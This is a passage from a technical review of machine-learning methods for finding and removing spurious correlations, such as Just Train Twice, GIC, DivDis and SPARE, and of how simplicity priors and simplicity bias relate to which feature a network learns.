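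The methods' accuracy also depends on how strongly the features are correlated in the unlabelled inputs. Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, measured this as the share of inputs on which the spurious rule gives the right answer. D-BAT worked best when the share was zero and DivDis when it was one half. Accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points as the share moved away from these values.

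DivDis and D-BAT suit different data because DivDis penalises statistical dependence between classifiers, while D-BAT penalises every agreement. If half the birds appear on the wrong background, a correct bird classifier agrees with a background classifier half the time, which is ideal for DivDis but not for D-BAT. If all the birds appear on the wrong background, the two classifiers always disagree, which suits D-BAT, but DivDis penalises them as completely dependent. If none do, neither method can separate the two rules and accuracy falls to chance. A developer who has not labelled the new inputs will often not know which case applies. *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) tries to make repair less sensitive to how many birds appear on the wrong background by training concepts that disagree confidently on only some of the new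 inputs. Its method matches or beats earlier ones on benchmarks with complete correlation.

Disagreement between the trained models is also weak evidence that they rely on meaningfully different features. A flexible network can fit the training labels and still label new inputs in almost any way. Benoit and colleagues prove that for n new inputs there can be 2n − 1 rules that all do no better than chance, even though any two of them agree on at most half of the inputs. In practice, finding useful rules depends on the network's inductive bias. On Waterbirds with complete correlation, moving from the best combination of architecture and pretraining to the second best lowered accuracy by up to 20 points, and training up to five models instead of two did not recover the loss. These tests always used the best of the trained models, so the loss did not come from selecting the wrong one.

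*Combining Diverse Feature Priors* (2021) is another example of selection by inductive bias. It trained image models on data in which a colour-related feature was spuriously correlated with the label, then trained them further on their own predictions for unlabelled images without that correlation. Standard models hardly improved, but models given mostly edges improved because their predictions on the new images already contradicted the spurious feature. The paper explicitly assumes that the correlation is absent from the unlabelled data, since otherwise no example there could contradict it.

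### Does a comparison set come free of assumptions?

GIC, the method introduced in *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation Requires Preciser Group Inference* (Han and Zou, 2024), needs a second dataset to compare with the training set. Han and Zou write that obtaining one "does not necessitate any assumptions", and they suggest a validation set, unlabelled test data or a non-uniform sample of the training set.

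GIC trains a classifier to detect a spurious feature that has not been identified in advance. Training favours predictions that closely match the training labels but whose relation to the labels changes between the training and comparison datasets. GIC uses the classifier's predictions to divide the training examples into groups, and an existing method then uses these groups to train the final model. On Waterbirds, with a labelled validation set for comparison, GIC raised worst-group accuracy from 62.6% to 86.3%.

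The claim does not hold, because the comparison set must already be shifted, with the groups in different proportions from the training set. Han and Zou write that without such a difference, the comparison term favours the intended or the spurious feature at random. GIC also assumes that whatever changes between the datasets is spurious. If the intended feature became less reliable in the comparison set, perhaps because of worse labelling, GIC could mark it for removal. When the comparison set has no labels, Han and Zou's proof further assumes that examples from the same group look alike in both datasets.

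Sampling the comparison set from the training data still requires an assumption. Han and Zou train an ordinary network and sample the examples it misclassifies more often than those it classifies correctly, which assumes that the misclassified examples are the exceptions to the spurious correlation. In the digit example, ordinary training relies on colour under both histories, so this sampling would make colour look spurious under both, which would be wrong for one of them. For Waterbirds and CelebA, Han and Zou also mixed the validation set into the training data before sampling, because the training data alone would have given too small a comparison set.

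Han and Zou's headline results also use group labels, because they decide when to stop training the final model by its worst-group accuracy on validation data with known groups. Without this stopping rule, the 86.3% on Waterbirds falls to 80.1%. That is still far above what ordinary training achieves, so GIC is a reasonable choice for a developer who has a shifted comparison set and good reason to think only the spurious correlation has shifted.

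### When nobody can see the disputed inputs

Alignment researchers call the problem at the bottom of the ranking "discriminating behaviourally identical classifiers". Two classifiers give the same output on every input in the labelled data, but only one does so in the intended way. The task is to determine which would be more accurate on the full range of inputs. In the relaxed version, the developer may see inputs on which the two disagree, but not the correct labels. In the hard version, the developer sees neither these inputs nor their labels, but may still use general data such as a language model's pretraining text.

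DivDis and D-BAT need the disputed inputs, so they belong to the relaxed version. The main candidate for the hard version is SHIFT, in which a person switches off the model's internal features that look irrelevant. Its labelled biographies are all of male professors or female nurses, with no female professors or male nurses.

SHIFT finds and interprets the model's internal features using a broad collection of text, which surely mentions some male nurses and female professors. One could object that SHIFT therefore gets such examples from elsewhere and is closer to the relaxed version. But the broad text is probably not essential for interpretation. A person who saw only the restricted biographies could still notice that a feature is active on female pronouns. They could not strictly rule out that it is active only on female pronouns that refer to a nurse, but this would be a strange thing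 for a feature to detect.

The reply is plausible for pronouns, but it replaces the missing examples with a judgement about which explanations are too strange to consider, and such judgements are likely to become harder with larger models and subtler behaviour. The reply also addresses only how the features are interpreted, not why the model has them. The language model learned from broad text, and it may represent gender and profession separately because that text contains people who break the correlation. A small network trained from scratch on the restricted biographies would have seen no such people, and might not have had a separate gender feature to switch off.

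## Assuming that the spurious feature is learned first

Many training sets contain exceptions to the spurious correlation but no record of which examples they are. If developers also have no environments, side variables or second dataset, they can look for the exceptions among a network's mistakes. Several methods train a network briefly, or deliberately weaken it, assuming it will mostly misclassify examples where the spurious feature points to the wrong label. They then give the misclassified examples more weight and train again.

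The assumption combines the claim that networks learn one feature well before another with the claim that the earlier feature is the one developers do not want. Researchers can test the first claim with experiments, but they cannot establish the second from the training data.

### Three ways to find the exceptions

In *Learning from Failure*, Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020) coloured handwritten digits so that each digit nearly always had its own colour, then trained networks to name either the digit or the colour. On test data without the correlation, accuracy was almost 100% for colours but 50.3% for digits, compared with 96.4% for a network trained to name digits on uncorrelated data. The correlation was equally strong in both tasks, but it harmed only the network trained to name digits, which was the harder task. As that network trained, its loss on digits in their usual colour fell quickly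 to near zero, while its loss on digits in other colours rose at first and started to fall only later.

Their method trains two networks side by side on the same batches. The biased network minimises a generalised cross-entropy loss,

(1 − p^q) / q,

where p is the probability that the network gives to the correct label and q is a setting between 0 and 1. The gradient of this loss is the ordinary gradient multiplied by p^q. If q is 0.5, an example with p = 0.81 keeps 90% of its usual influence on the network, and one with p = 0.01 keeps only 10%. The biased network therefore concentrates on examples it already classifies well, which strengthens its early preferences.

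The other network uses the ordinary loss but multiplies each example's loss by

W = L_B / (L_B + L_D),

where L_B and L_D are the biased and the debiased network's ordinary losses on that example. Suppose the debiased network is undecided and gives the correct label a probability of 0.5. If the biased network gives it 0.99, as it might for a common colour and digit pair, the weight is 0.01. If the biased network gives it 0.1, as it might for an exception, the weight is 0.77.

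Deliberately weakening the biased network was essential. When Nam and colleagues trained it with the ordinary loss instead, final accuracy on digits was 49.9%, no better than with ordinary training, compared with 74.0% for the full method. A network trained with the ordinary loss also learns part of the intended feature, so its mistakes identify the exceptions less reliably.

Just Train Twice, from Liu and colleagues, is simpler and trains the networks one after the other:

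1. Train an ordinary network for T epochs, where an epoch is one pass through the training set.
2. Collect every training example that this network misclassifies. These form the error set.
3. Build a new training set in which each member of the error set appears k times and every other example appears once.
4. Train the final network on the new set with the ordinary loss.

Stopping early matters because a network that has memorised the training set makes no mistakes on it, so its error set is empty. On Waterbirds, the final worst-group accuracy was high when T was between 40 and 60 and lower outside that range. The developers choose T and k using a validation set with group labels, so the method still needs some group labels.

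SPARE, introduced in *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias* (Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2023), trains a network for one or two epochs and then clusters the examples within each class by the network's outputs. It chooses the number of clusters using a standard measure of how well they separate. Each example gets a weight of 1 divided by the size of its cluster, raised to a power that also depends on the separation, and examples are sampled in proportion to these weights in the second round of training. If the early network relies on the background, waterbirds on land should get outputs unlike those of other waterbirds and fall into a small cluster with a large weight, even if the network classifies some of them correctly.

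### How well the error set matches the exceptions

Liu and colleagues compared worst-group accuracy on four datasets, two of which are text. MultiNLI contains sentence pairs in which negation words correlate with the label, and CivilComments contains online comments in which mentions of demographic groups correlate with toxicity.

| Method | Group labels in training | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
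|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | No | 72.6% | 47.2% | 67.9% | 57.4% |
| Learning from Failure | No | 78.0% | 77.2% | 70.2% | 58.8% |
| Just Train Twice | No | 86.7% | 81.1% | 72.6% | 69.3% |
| Group DRO | Yes | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% | 69.9% |

On average, Just Train Twice closed 75% of the gap between ordinary training and Group DRO, but it lowered average accuracy from 97.3% to 93.3% on Waterbirds and from 95.6% to 88.0% on CelebA. The CivilComments result is weaker evidence for the premise, since Liu and colleagues note that simply balancing the labels does about as well as Group DRO there.

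The error set matches the exceptions less closely than these scores might suggest. On Waterbirds, it contained 87.5% of the worst group, waterbirds on land (its recall), but these made up only 19.1% of the set (its precision). Liu and colleagues also report how over-represented each group was in the set, which makes it possible to estimate its composition.

| Group | Training images | In the error set | Share of the group caught | Share of the error set |
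|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 49 | 88% | 19% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | about 68 | 37% | 26% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | about 135 | 13% | 53% |
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | about 4 | 0.1% | 1% |

More than half of the misclassified images showed waterbirds on water, for which the background predicts the right label. Liu and colleagues suspect that this is because only 23% of the training images show waterbirds, so a briefly trained network tends to predict "landbird". On CelebA, where blond hair is the rare label, about three quarters of the error set were blond women. An early network's mistakes therefore reflect a rare label as well as a spurious feature.

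Yet the low precision does little harm. Many of the false alarms are landbirds on water, which are useful because they are exceptions too and also have low accuracy after ordinary training. Others are waterbirds on water, which help correct the shortage of waterbirds. When Liu and colleagues removed them from the error set, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.7%. Landbirds on land, the group that least needs more weight, are almost absent from the error set.

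The effect on the background is also large enough. The background matches the label in 95% of the original training set but in only about 54% of the error set. As developers add more copies of the error set, the match rate in the training data moves toward 54%, where the background is almost useless as a predictor. The choice of individual pictures in the error set hardly matters. When Liu and colleagues replaced each one with a random picture from the same group, worst-group accuracy was still 86%.

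In Yang and colleagues' runs, balancing the labels alone left worst-group accuracy at 62.8% on Waterbirds and 46.1% on CelebA, about the same as ordinary training. Just Train Twice reached 83.1% and 81.5%, respectively, and SPARE reached 91.6% and 90.3%.

Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, state the premise as a formula. Suppose that the correlation holds in a share ρ of the training set and that the early network gives the answer suggested by the spurious feature with probability 1 − ε. Then the share of exceptions among its mistakes is

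(1 − ε)(1 − ρ) / [ερ + (1 − ε)(1 − ρ)].

With ρ = 0.95 and ε = 0.02, exceptions make up 72% of the error set. If ε rises to 0.2, their share drops to 17%, so even a network that usually follows the spurious feature can misclassify mostly ordinary examples. Just Train Twice's first network on Waterbirds doesn't fit the formula well, because it misclassified about 3% of the matching pictures but only about half of the exceptions.

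### The same weights under both histories

In the two-feature distribution from Lin and colleagues' impossibility theorem, shape matches the label 75% of the time and colour 85% of the time, whether the invariant feature is shape or colour. If the first network learns the colour rule, it is wrong on 15% of the examples. Upweighting those examples by a factor of 0.85 / 0.15, or about 5.67, gives them the same total weight as the examples it gets right.

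| Features that match the label | Share of the data | Weight | Weighted share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.6375 | 1 | 0.6375 |
| Shape only | 0.1125 | 5.67 | 0.6375 |
| Colour only | 0.2125 | 1 | 0.2125 |
| Neither | 0.0375 | 5.67 | 0.2125 |

The weighted shares add up to 1.7. Colour matches the label in 0.85 of that, exactly half, so it no longer helps predict the label. Shape matches in 1.275, which is still 75%. Using colour as well as shape doesn't improve the prediction, so the best rule on the weighted data uses shape alone.

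The factor does not have to be exact, since any value between about 1.9, the threshold given earlier, and 17 leads to the shape rule. Above 17, the examples that match neither feature outweigh those that match both, and the best rule is to answer the opposite of what the colour suggests.

This repair would raise accuracy from 10% to 75% on the Colored MNIST test set, where shape is invariant, but lower it from 85% to 10% on the MCOLOR test set, where colour is invariant. Upweighting removes whichever feature the first network relied on, so it is a repair only under the assumption that developers do not want that feature.

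### What theory supports

Just Train Twice depends on models learning spurious features faster than other features, a premise that until recently rested mostly on experiments. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, write that it had lacked theoretical justification, and they prove it for one kind of problem.

Each input is a list of d numbers, each either −1 or +1. The label is the exclusive-or (XOR) of the first two numbers, y = −x₁x₂, which is +1 when they differ and −1 when they are equal. Neither number predicts the label on its own. The third number, x₃, is the spurious feature, and it equals the label in all but a fraction λ of the examples. The remaining numbers are random noise. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) trains both layers of a two-layer network at once, repeatedly adjusting the weights to reduce the loss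 on a small batch of fresh examples.

The theorem requires λ to shrink faster than 1/log d as d grows, along with conditions on the network's width, starting weights, learning rate η and batch size. Then, for a large enough constant C and with probability at least 1 − d^(−C), after on the order of log(d)/η training steps,

- accuracy on examples that follow the correlation is at least 1 − d^(−C);
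- accuracy on the exceptions is at most d^(−C).

For some starting weights, slightly fewer steps are enough. Without the spurious feature, a network of this kind would learn XOR in about log(d)/η steps. With it, the network almost always follows the spurious feature, even when that gives the wrong answer. Unless examples where the feature fails are extremely rare, they would make up nearly all of the network's mistakes, which is the ideal case for Just Train Twice.

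The proof tracks the two features through training. The shortcut starts to grow almost immediately because x₃ correlates with the label by itself. XOR depends on a combination of two numbers, so its initial gradient is smaller by a factor of about √d. Both features then grow by a similar proportion at each step, but the shortcut is already much larger. Once the network classifies most examples confidently, those examples contribute little gradient, and the XOR feature nearly stops growing.

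The condition on λ requires the correlation to become almost complete as the inputs get longer. When λ is constant, the early part of the proof still shows that the shortcut is learned first, but the later suppression of XOR does not follow. The shortcut stops growing when the network's confidence in it matches its real reliability, 1 − λ, so the exceptions still influence training enough for the network to learn XOR. In simulations with d = 100 and a large enough λ, the network eventually learned XOR and classified both kinds of example correctly, though it also kept the shortcut.

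Methods that look for early mistakes face a trade-off. When exceptions to the shortcut are rarer, developers have longer to catch the network relying on it, but fewer examples to upweight. In an idealised version with one neuron, the XOR feature grows at the rate 2λ(1 − λ) log((1 − λ)/λ), where λ is the fraction of exceptions. Reducing λ from 10% to 1% cuts this rate to about a quarter and leaves a tenth as many exceptions.

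*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* gives a condition that also covers weaker correlations, for networks whose training is close to linear. If β_s and β_c measure how strong the spurious and intended features are, and the correlation holds in a share α of the training set, the network learns the spurious feature first when

β_s (2α − 1) > β_c.

If the spurious feature is strong enough, the examples that break the correlation have an expected loss above log 2 early in training, and all other examples have one below it. Log 2 is the loss of a 50/50 prediction. In Waterbirds, where the correlation holds in 95% of the examples, the background has to be only 1.11 times as strong as the bird. If the correlation held in 60%, the background would have to be five times as strong.

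### Spurious features that do not come first

Both results assume that the spurious feature is easier to learn than the intended one. In *Complexity Matters*, Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) tested what happens when the difference in difficulty is smaller. They built datasets from two families of functions whose difficulty they could control. A parity function multiplies several inputs of −1 or +1, and a network that has found all but one of them still cannot predict the product. A staircase function is the sign of the sum x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + …, which a network can learn one term at a time.

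When the spurious feature was a much easier parity function than the intended feature, the network learned it first, and both Just Train Twice and SPARE found the exceptions. The methods had difficulty with staircase functions, where the network learned both features at the same time, and with composite images that combined harder intended and spurious features. In these cases, the overlap between the examples they selected and the real exceptions stayed below 0.5, and upweighting the selected examples did not improve worst-group accuracy.

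The overlap figure is weaker evidence against the premise than the lack of any improvement in worst-group accuracy. The figure is a Jaccard score, which divides the number of examples in both sets by the number in either. Just Train Twice works on Waterbirds even though its error set there has a Jaccard score of only about 0.31 with the 240 exceptions.

A spurious feature can do harm even if it is not learned first. Qiu and colleagues found that even a spurious feature almost as complex as the intended one slowed learning of the intended feature, which led to worse results when data were limited. This conflicts with Nam and colleagues' conclusion that a correlation does harm only when the spurious feature is easier to learn, but their experiments compared pairs that differ greatly in difficulty, such as colour and digit, so they could have missed the cases in between. In those cases, the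 model would need repair, but developers could not use an early network's mistakes to work out how to repair it.

Qiu and colleagues also argue that the usual benchmarks favour these methods because the spurious features in those benchmarks are much simpler than the intended ones, so high scores there are weak evidence that the methods work on datasets with subtler spurious features.

Which feature a network learns first can also depend on the training algorithm. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) compared SGD with Adam, which adjusts the step size for each weight, on the kind of data Qiu and colleagues used. Networks trained with SGD relied heavily on the simple spurious feature, while those trained with Adam learned more of the intended one. Training the first network with Adam may therefore produce a better classifier but a less useful list of mistakes. Liu and colleagues report that using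 different optimisers for the two networks sometimes helped.

### Weak, multiple and mislabelled

Weak spurious correlations are a problem because they cause fewer of the model's early mistakes. *NeuronTune* (2025) derives conditions under which more than half of a model's mistakes are exceptions to the correlation. Two of the conditions are that the spurious feature accompanies its label more than three quarters of the time and that the intended feature is much noisier. These conditions are sufficient rather than necessary, but they are demanding.

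A pattern that appears in only a few training examples is harder still to detect, since it can hardly dominate what a network learns early in training. Such a pattern can still persist. *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks* (2022) tried two methods of making trained networks forget every example that contained a rare spurious pattern. On all three datasets, the networks relied on the pattern about as much as before.

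When a dataset has several spurious features, an error set may reflect only some of them. In the image dataset UrbanCars, the task is to tell city cars from country cars, and the label correlates with both the background and a nearby object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. Yang and colleagues measured how far accuracy fell when one or both of these cues matched the other class.

| Method | Epochs before looking for exceptions | Wrong background | Wrong object | Both wrong |
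|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just Train Twice | 1 | −8.1 | −13.3 | −40.1 |
| Just Train Twice | 2 | −23.3 | −5.3 | −52.1 |
| SPARE | 2 | −5.3 | −3.1 | −8.9 |

A second epoch made Just Train Twice less sensitive to the object but much more sensitive to the background. Yang and colleagues explain that the method finds too few exceptions and has to upweight them heavily, which strengthens any other correlation among them. SPARE avoids most of this by forming several clusters in each class. Its exact score is unclear because Yang and colleagues report a worst-group accuracy of 76.9%, while the drops in the table imply about 87.7%. Both figures are well above the 55.8% for Just Train Twice. The premise seems to hold here, since the early outputs contain enough information about both cues. The weakness is in reducing those outputs to a single list of mistakes.

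Wrong labels are a more basic difficulty. *A Simple Remedy for Dataset Bias via Self-Influence* (2024) points out that mislabelled examples and exceptions both contradict the dominant features that the model has learned. The paper therefore borrows techniques for detecting wrong labels, but for the same reason a search for exceptions will also turn up wrong labels.

Suppose that 5% of the birds in a dataset like Waterbirds are on the wrong background and that 5% of all labels are wrong at random. The predictions of a network that used only the background would disagree with the labels of the correctly labelled exceptions (4.75% of the data) and of the mislabelled birds on matching backgrounds (another 4.75%), so half of the error set would have wrong labels. Low precision in the error set does little harm when the extra examples are correctly labelled waterbirds, but here upweighting would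 train the final network on thousands of copies of mislabelled examples.

Garg and colleagues acknowledge another limit, which applies to any method that sorts examples by difficulty. If the exceptions are easy to learn, the network classifies them correctly early in training and the method cannot find them.

### Looking for exceptions after training

A network from early in training is useful only if someone knows when to stop training. Kumar avoids this choice by examining a fully trained network. If that network has memorised the exceptions, slightly altering a picture should change its answer more often for the exceptions than for the pictures it classifies by a shared rule.

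The method blurs every training picture and flags those whose predicted label changes. It then divides each class into flagged and unflagged pictures and retrains the network, sampling the four resulting groups equally often. On Waterbirds, blurring changed the predicted label for 70.7% of the landbirds on water and 69.6% of the waterbirds on land, but for only 7.3% of the landbirds on land and 3.5% of the waterbirds on water. Of the 462 flagged pictures, 169 were exceptions, for a precision of 36.6% and a recall of 70.4%. The flagged set included most of the landbirds on water, which Just Train Twice's error set did not.

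Retraining raised worst-group accuracy from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% when Kumar used the true groups. The evidence is thin because it comes from one dataset and one random seed, and Kumar did not test other blur sizes or run a matched comparison with other methods. Still, the result suggests that developers may not have to catch a network at the right point in training.

Kumar's method still assumes that the shared rule is the spurious one. If the network classified most pictures by the bird and had memorised a few mislabelled ones, the blur would presumably flag the mislabelled ones instead. The choice of blur may add a second assumption, that the spurious feature is coarse. Kumar chose a blur that destroys fine detail but preserves coarse structure and colour, which suits a spurious feature such as a lake or a forest. The flagged pictures may be ones the network had memorised,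 as Kumar argues, or ones for which it needed details of the bird that the blur removed. If the spurious feature were a fine detail, such as the small metal token in the chest X-rays, blurring could remove it and might change the answers on ordinary examples more than on the exceptions.

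## Assuming that the intended rule is the simpler one

Methods that look for an early network's mistakes treat the easily learned feature as the one to remove. Under Occam's razor, the simpler of two rules that explain the data equally well is more likely to be right, which favors keeping that feature. A preference for simple rules also lets us choose between the rules when the correlation is complete and there are no exceptions to find.

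### How a simplicity prior works

A simplicity prior gives each rule r a starting probability that falls as its description gets longer:

P(r) ∝ 2^(−L(r)),

where L(r) is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes the rule. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, discusses the best-known version, the Solomonoff prior, which can be thought of roughly as the chance of producing the data by feeding random bits to a computer. A particular program of L bits has a chance of 2^(−L) of coming up in L coin tosses. Other formulas are possible, since any decreasing function of complexity could be used, as *Algorithmic Information Theory*, a non-technical guide to the field, points out.

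Once the data D arrive, the odds between rules A and B become

P(A | D) / P(B | D) = [P(D | A) / P(D | B)] × 2^(L(B) − L(A)).

Suppose that the type of bird matches the background in every training picture, and that the background rule is 10 bits shorter than the bird rule. Both rules predict every label, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds are 2^10, or 1,024 to 1, in favour of the background rule. A million more pictures of the same kind would leave the odds unchanged, because each one multiplies them by 1. The prior favours the background rule whether the developer wants to sort birds or landscapes.

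The prior also limits the combined probability of longer explanations. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) states that all programs at least k bits longer than the shortest one that fits the data have a combined probability of at most C · 2^(−k), for some constant C.

Exceptions make the background rule longer to describe. In the real Waterbirds training set, the background predicts the wrong label for 240 of the 4,795 pictures, and specifying which ones takes about 1,370 bits. If the bird determines every label, the prior therefore favours the bird rule unless its description is over 1,370 bits longer than that of the background rule without its exceptions. With ten times as many pictures and the same share of exceptions, the threshold would be about 13,700 bits. Recognising a waterbird from raw pixels may well take more than that, so the prior could still favour the background rule plus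 a list of exceptions.

### The choice of description language

A rule's length depends on the language that describes it. Neth illustrates this with a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Every emerald observed so far fits both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", where grue means green if already observed and blue otherwise. The green rule is shorter in a language that has a basic word for green, but longer in one that has a basic word for grue instead.

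The choice of description language can also determine which rule is simpler when classifying birds. Suppose one language describes the background rule in 20 bits and the bird rule in 30, while another has a built-in bird detector and needs 20 bits for the bird rule and 30 for the background rule. If each extra bit halves a rule's probability, the first language gives odds of 1,024 to 1 for the background rule, and the second gives the same odds for the bird rule.

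The usual reply is the invariance theorem. *The Relativity of Induction* (2020) explains that switching between two universal languages changes the length of any description by at most a constant that depends only on the two languages. The paper concludes that enough data will override the choice of language.

This reply doesn't help when the correlation is complete. Changing the language can change each rule's length by up to c bits, and so the gap between two rules by up to 2c. A rule that is 10 bits shorter is therefore guaranteed to stay shorter only if c is less than 5, but c is roughly the length of a program that translates one language into the other, which is normally far more than five bits. Data can't override the prior either, because the rules predict the same label for every example. Neth adds that no computer can calculate the Solomonoff prior exactly, and that computable approximations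 to it do not always converge as data accumulate.

Choosing the description language is therefore part of the assumption. For example, someone who measures description length in terms of a pretrained network's features assumes that pretraining made the intended feature easy to describe.

### Opposite conclusions from the same ranking

Just Train Twice and similar methods also rank features by something like simplicity, but they try to remove the top-ranked feature. If both approaches ranked two completely correlated features in the same order, one would keep the feature that the other removed. Neither approach can be a general rule, because colour is presumably simpler than shape in both Colored MNIST and its twin MCOLOR, but it is the intended feature only in MCOLOR.

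Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, made the early experimental case for suspecting simple features. They measured a feature's simplicity by the fewest straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify as well as the feature allows. The boundary needs one piece if positive values always mean one class and negative values the other, and four if the two classes alternate across five bands of values.

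One of their datasets had 50 features, each sufficient to predict every label. One feature needed a decision boundary with a single linear piece, and the other 49 needed four pieces each. When the researchers broke the link between all 49 complex features and the label after training, the networks' predictions didn't change, but breaking it for the simple feature reduced their accuracy to chance. The result was the same with 249 complex features.

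They found the same pattern in pictures that each joined a digit with a vehicle, like those in Pagliardini and colleagues' test. Four standard image networks relied only on the digit, even though a network trained on the vehicles alone reached 95.4% accuracy.

In another test, the simple feature allowed only 95% accuracy, while each complex feature allowed 100%. Networks of six sizes still relied on the simple feature and scored 94% to 95% on new data. With the simple feature removed, they reached 100%.

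A simplicity prior would not have led to this result. The simple feature carried no information about the label in 10% of the examples, so a perfect rule would gain one bit of evidence over the simple feature from each of those. If the prior favoured the simple feature by 10 bits, about 100 examples would cancel that advantage. The networks' preference, often called simplicity bias, is therefore not just a prior that evidence can correct. Their training accuracy of at least 98% suggests that they memorised many of the examples whose labels the simple feature could not predict.

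### Short, early and easy to extract

The word "simple" can mean that a rule has a short description, that a network learns it early, or that a network can easily extract the relevant feature from the input. These properties often occur together, but experiments have shown that a rule can have one without another.

In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguished how well a feature predicts the label from its availability, meaning how easily a network can extract it. Their artificial inputs were lists of 100 numbers that combined two hidden values. The sign of the intended value matched the label 90% of the time. The spurious value was no more reliable, but they amplified it, in some tests by a factor of 64 relative to the intended one. They compared each network's reliance on the spurious value with that of the statistically best classifier.

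When the values were equally reliable, networks relied more on the amplified one. With enough amplification, they did so even when it was less reliable. This bias was stronger in deeper networks and nearly absent in linear models.

An approximate theory by Hermann and colleagues estimates how much amplification makes up for a feature's lower reliability in a wide two-layer network with ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero. The network is more sensitive to the feature with the larger product a · μ, where a is the amplification and μ is the number of standard deviations that corresponds to the feature's accuracy. An accuracy of 90% gives μ = 1.28, and 85% gives 1.04, so the network is more sensitive to the 85% feature once that feature's amplification is more than about 1.24 times that of the 90% feature. A feature with 60% accuracy would need about five times the amplification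 of the 90% feature.

Amplification barely changes the length of a rule's description, since both rules only require reading the sign of one value. Hermann and colleagues found the same effect in pictures of a circle and a square, where each shape's colour was one feature. ResNet-18, a standard image network, relied too heavily on the circle's colour when the circle was larger, even if that colour was the worse predictor. On Waterbirds, shrinking the background or removing its colour improved accuracy on birds whose background did not match.

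A rule can also have a short description and still be hard to learn. Addition modulo 27 takes one line to write down, but in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (Teney, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), small ReLU networks trained on it fitted the training examples long before they could handle new ones. LaBonte and Muthukumar proved that a network can learn a spurious feature before it learns exclusive-or, another short rule.

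| Meaning of "simple" | What it depends on | Example where it differs from the others |
|---|---|---|
| Short description | The rule and the language | Modular addition is short, but ReLU networks learn it late |
| Learned early | The training run | A different activation function speeds up modular addition about tenfold |
| Easy to extract | How the input encodes the feature, and the architecture | Two shapes with equally short colour rules, one larger than the other |

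If a network learns the background rule before the intended one, that is only weak evidence that the background rule has a shorter description. The order reflects the training run, and perhaps how much of the picture the background fills.

### Where each assumption has been right

Teney and colleagues looked for tasks on which a preference for simple functions is harmful. They changed the activation function, the non-linear function that each unit applies to its input. ReLU, the usual choice, appears to be a main source of simplicity bias. Their method represents the activation function as about 50 points joined by straight lines. An inner loop trains a network with this function, and an outer loop adjusts the points to improve accuracy on held-out data.

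For ordinary image classification, the search for a better activation function brought almost no improvement. Starting from ReLU, it found a slightly smoother curve, very similar to one already in wide use. The researchers then kept the same images and labels but had networks output the class as a number, such as the value of a handwritten digit, instead of choosing among ten categories. Here the learned activation functions clearly helped, and networks that computed more complex functions were more accurate. Whether a preference for simplicity suits a task can therefore depend on the form of the output.

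Results were also mixed on 16 tabular datasets, where the best level of complexity varied by dataset. On 22 arithmetic-like tasks, a single activation function learned from all of them averaged 61.5% accuracy, compared with 19.9% for ReLU.

*A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (Chang, Wang and Sun, 2025) studied CLIP, a larger type of model that matches images with text, and measured simplicity bias by comparing a model's sensitivity to coarse and fine patterns in an image. Models with a stronger bias towards coarse patterns generalised better to shifted versions of two image datasets, but were worse at resisting attacks that make small, deliberate changes to an image.

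Simple functions have thus worked well for standard image classification, some tabular data and some kinds of shift. Most of these results measure accuracy, however, and do not show that the models used the intended feature. It was right to suspect the easy feature on Waterbirds, Colored MNIST and the joined pictures of digits and vehicles, because the designers paired an easy spurious feature with a harder intended one. It would have been wrong to suspect it for the networks that Nam and colleagues trained to name a digit's colour, because there the easy feature was the intended one.

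### Changing the preference

A network's preference for one feature can change with its activation function, so "the feature that networks prefer" is an incomplete description. Teney and colleagues showed this with pictures that joined a handwritten digit to a photograph, both of which predicted the label in training. A ReLU network used only the digit, and its accuracy was at chance (10%) when only the photograph was informative. The researchers then learned one activation function that favoured the digit and another that favoured the photograph. Each shifted the network's reliance as intended, but with enough training the networks drifted back towards the digit.

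The researchers learned each function using a validation set in which only the desired half of the picture predicted the label. The architecture changed the preference, but this shifted data determined the direction of the change.

The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, can also have a large effect. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* trained the same networks at a range of learning rates and tested them on data without the spurious correlation. Accuracy generally rose with the learning rate. The table shows the lowest and highest accuracy across these rates. Double MNIST places two digits side by side, and the left digit is the intended feature. The CelebA figures are for the worst-performing group.

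| Dataset | Network | Lowest accuracy | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double MNIST | ResNet-50 | 42.0% | 95.7% |
| Colored MNIST | ResNet-50 | 55.7% | 86.4% |
| Colored MNIST | Fully connected | 72.7% | 76.1% |
| Digits joined to photographs | ResNet-18 | 26.2% | 47.5% |
| CelebA | Swin Transformer | 40.9% | 48.2% |

In the paper's explanation, a network that has learned the spurious feature misclassifies the exceptions. Large steps make the network's outputs grow quickly, which makes these mistakes more confident. The usual loss penalizes confident mistakes heavily, so the exceptions come to dominate training.

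Suppose that exceptions make up 2.5% of the data, as in Colored MNIST, and that the network favours the spurious answer by the same margin on every example. If that margin is 2 in log-odds, the exceptions account for about 30% of the total loss, and if it is 6, they account for about 98%. A large learning rate therefore has much the same effect as giving the exceptions more weight, without anyone identifying them. Like other forms of reweighting, it cannot work when the spurious correlation has no exceptions.

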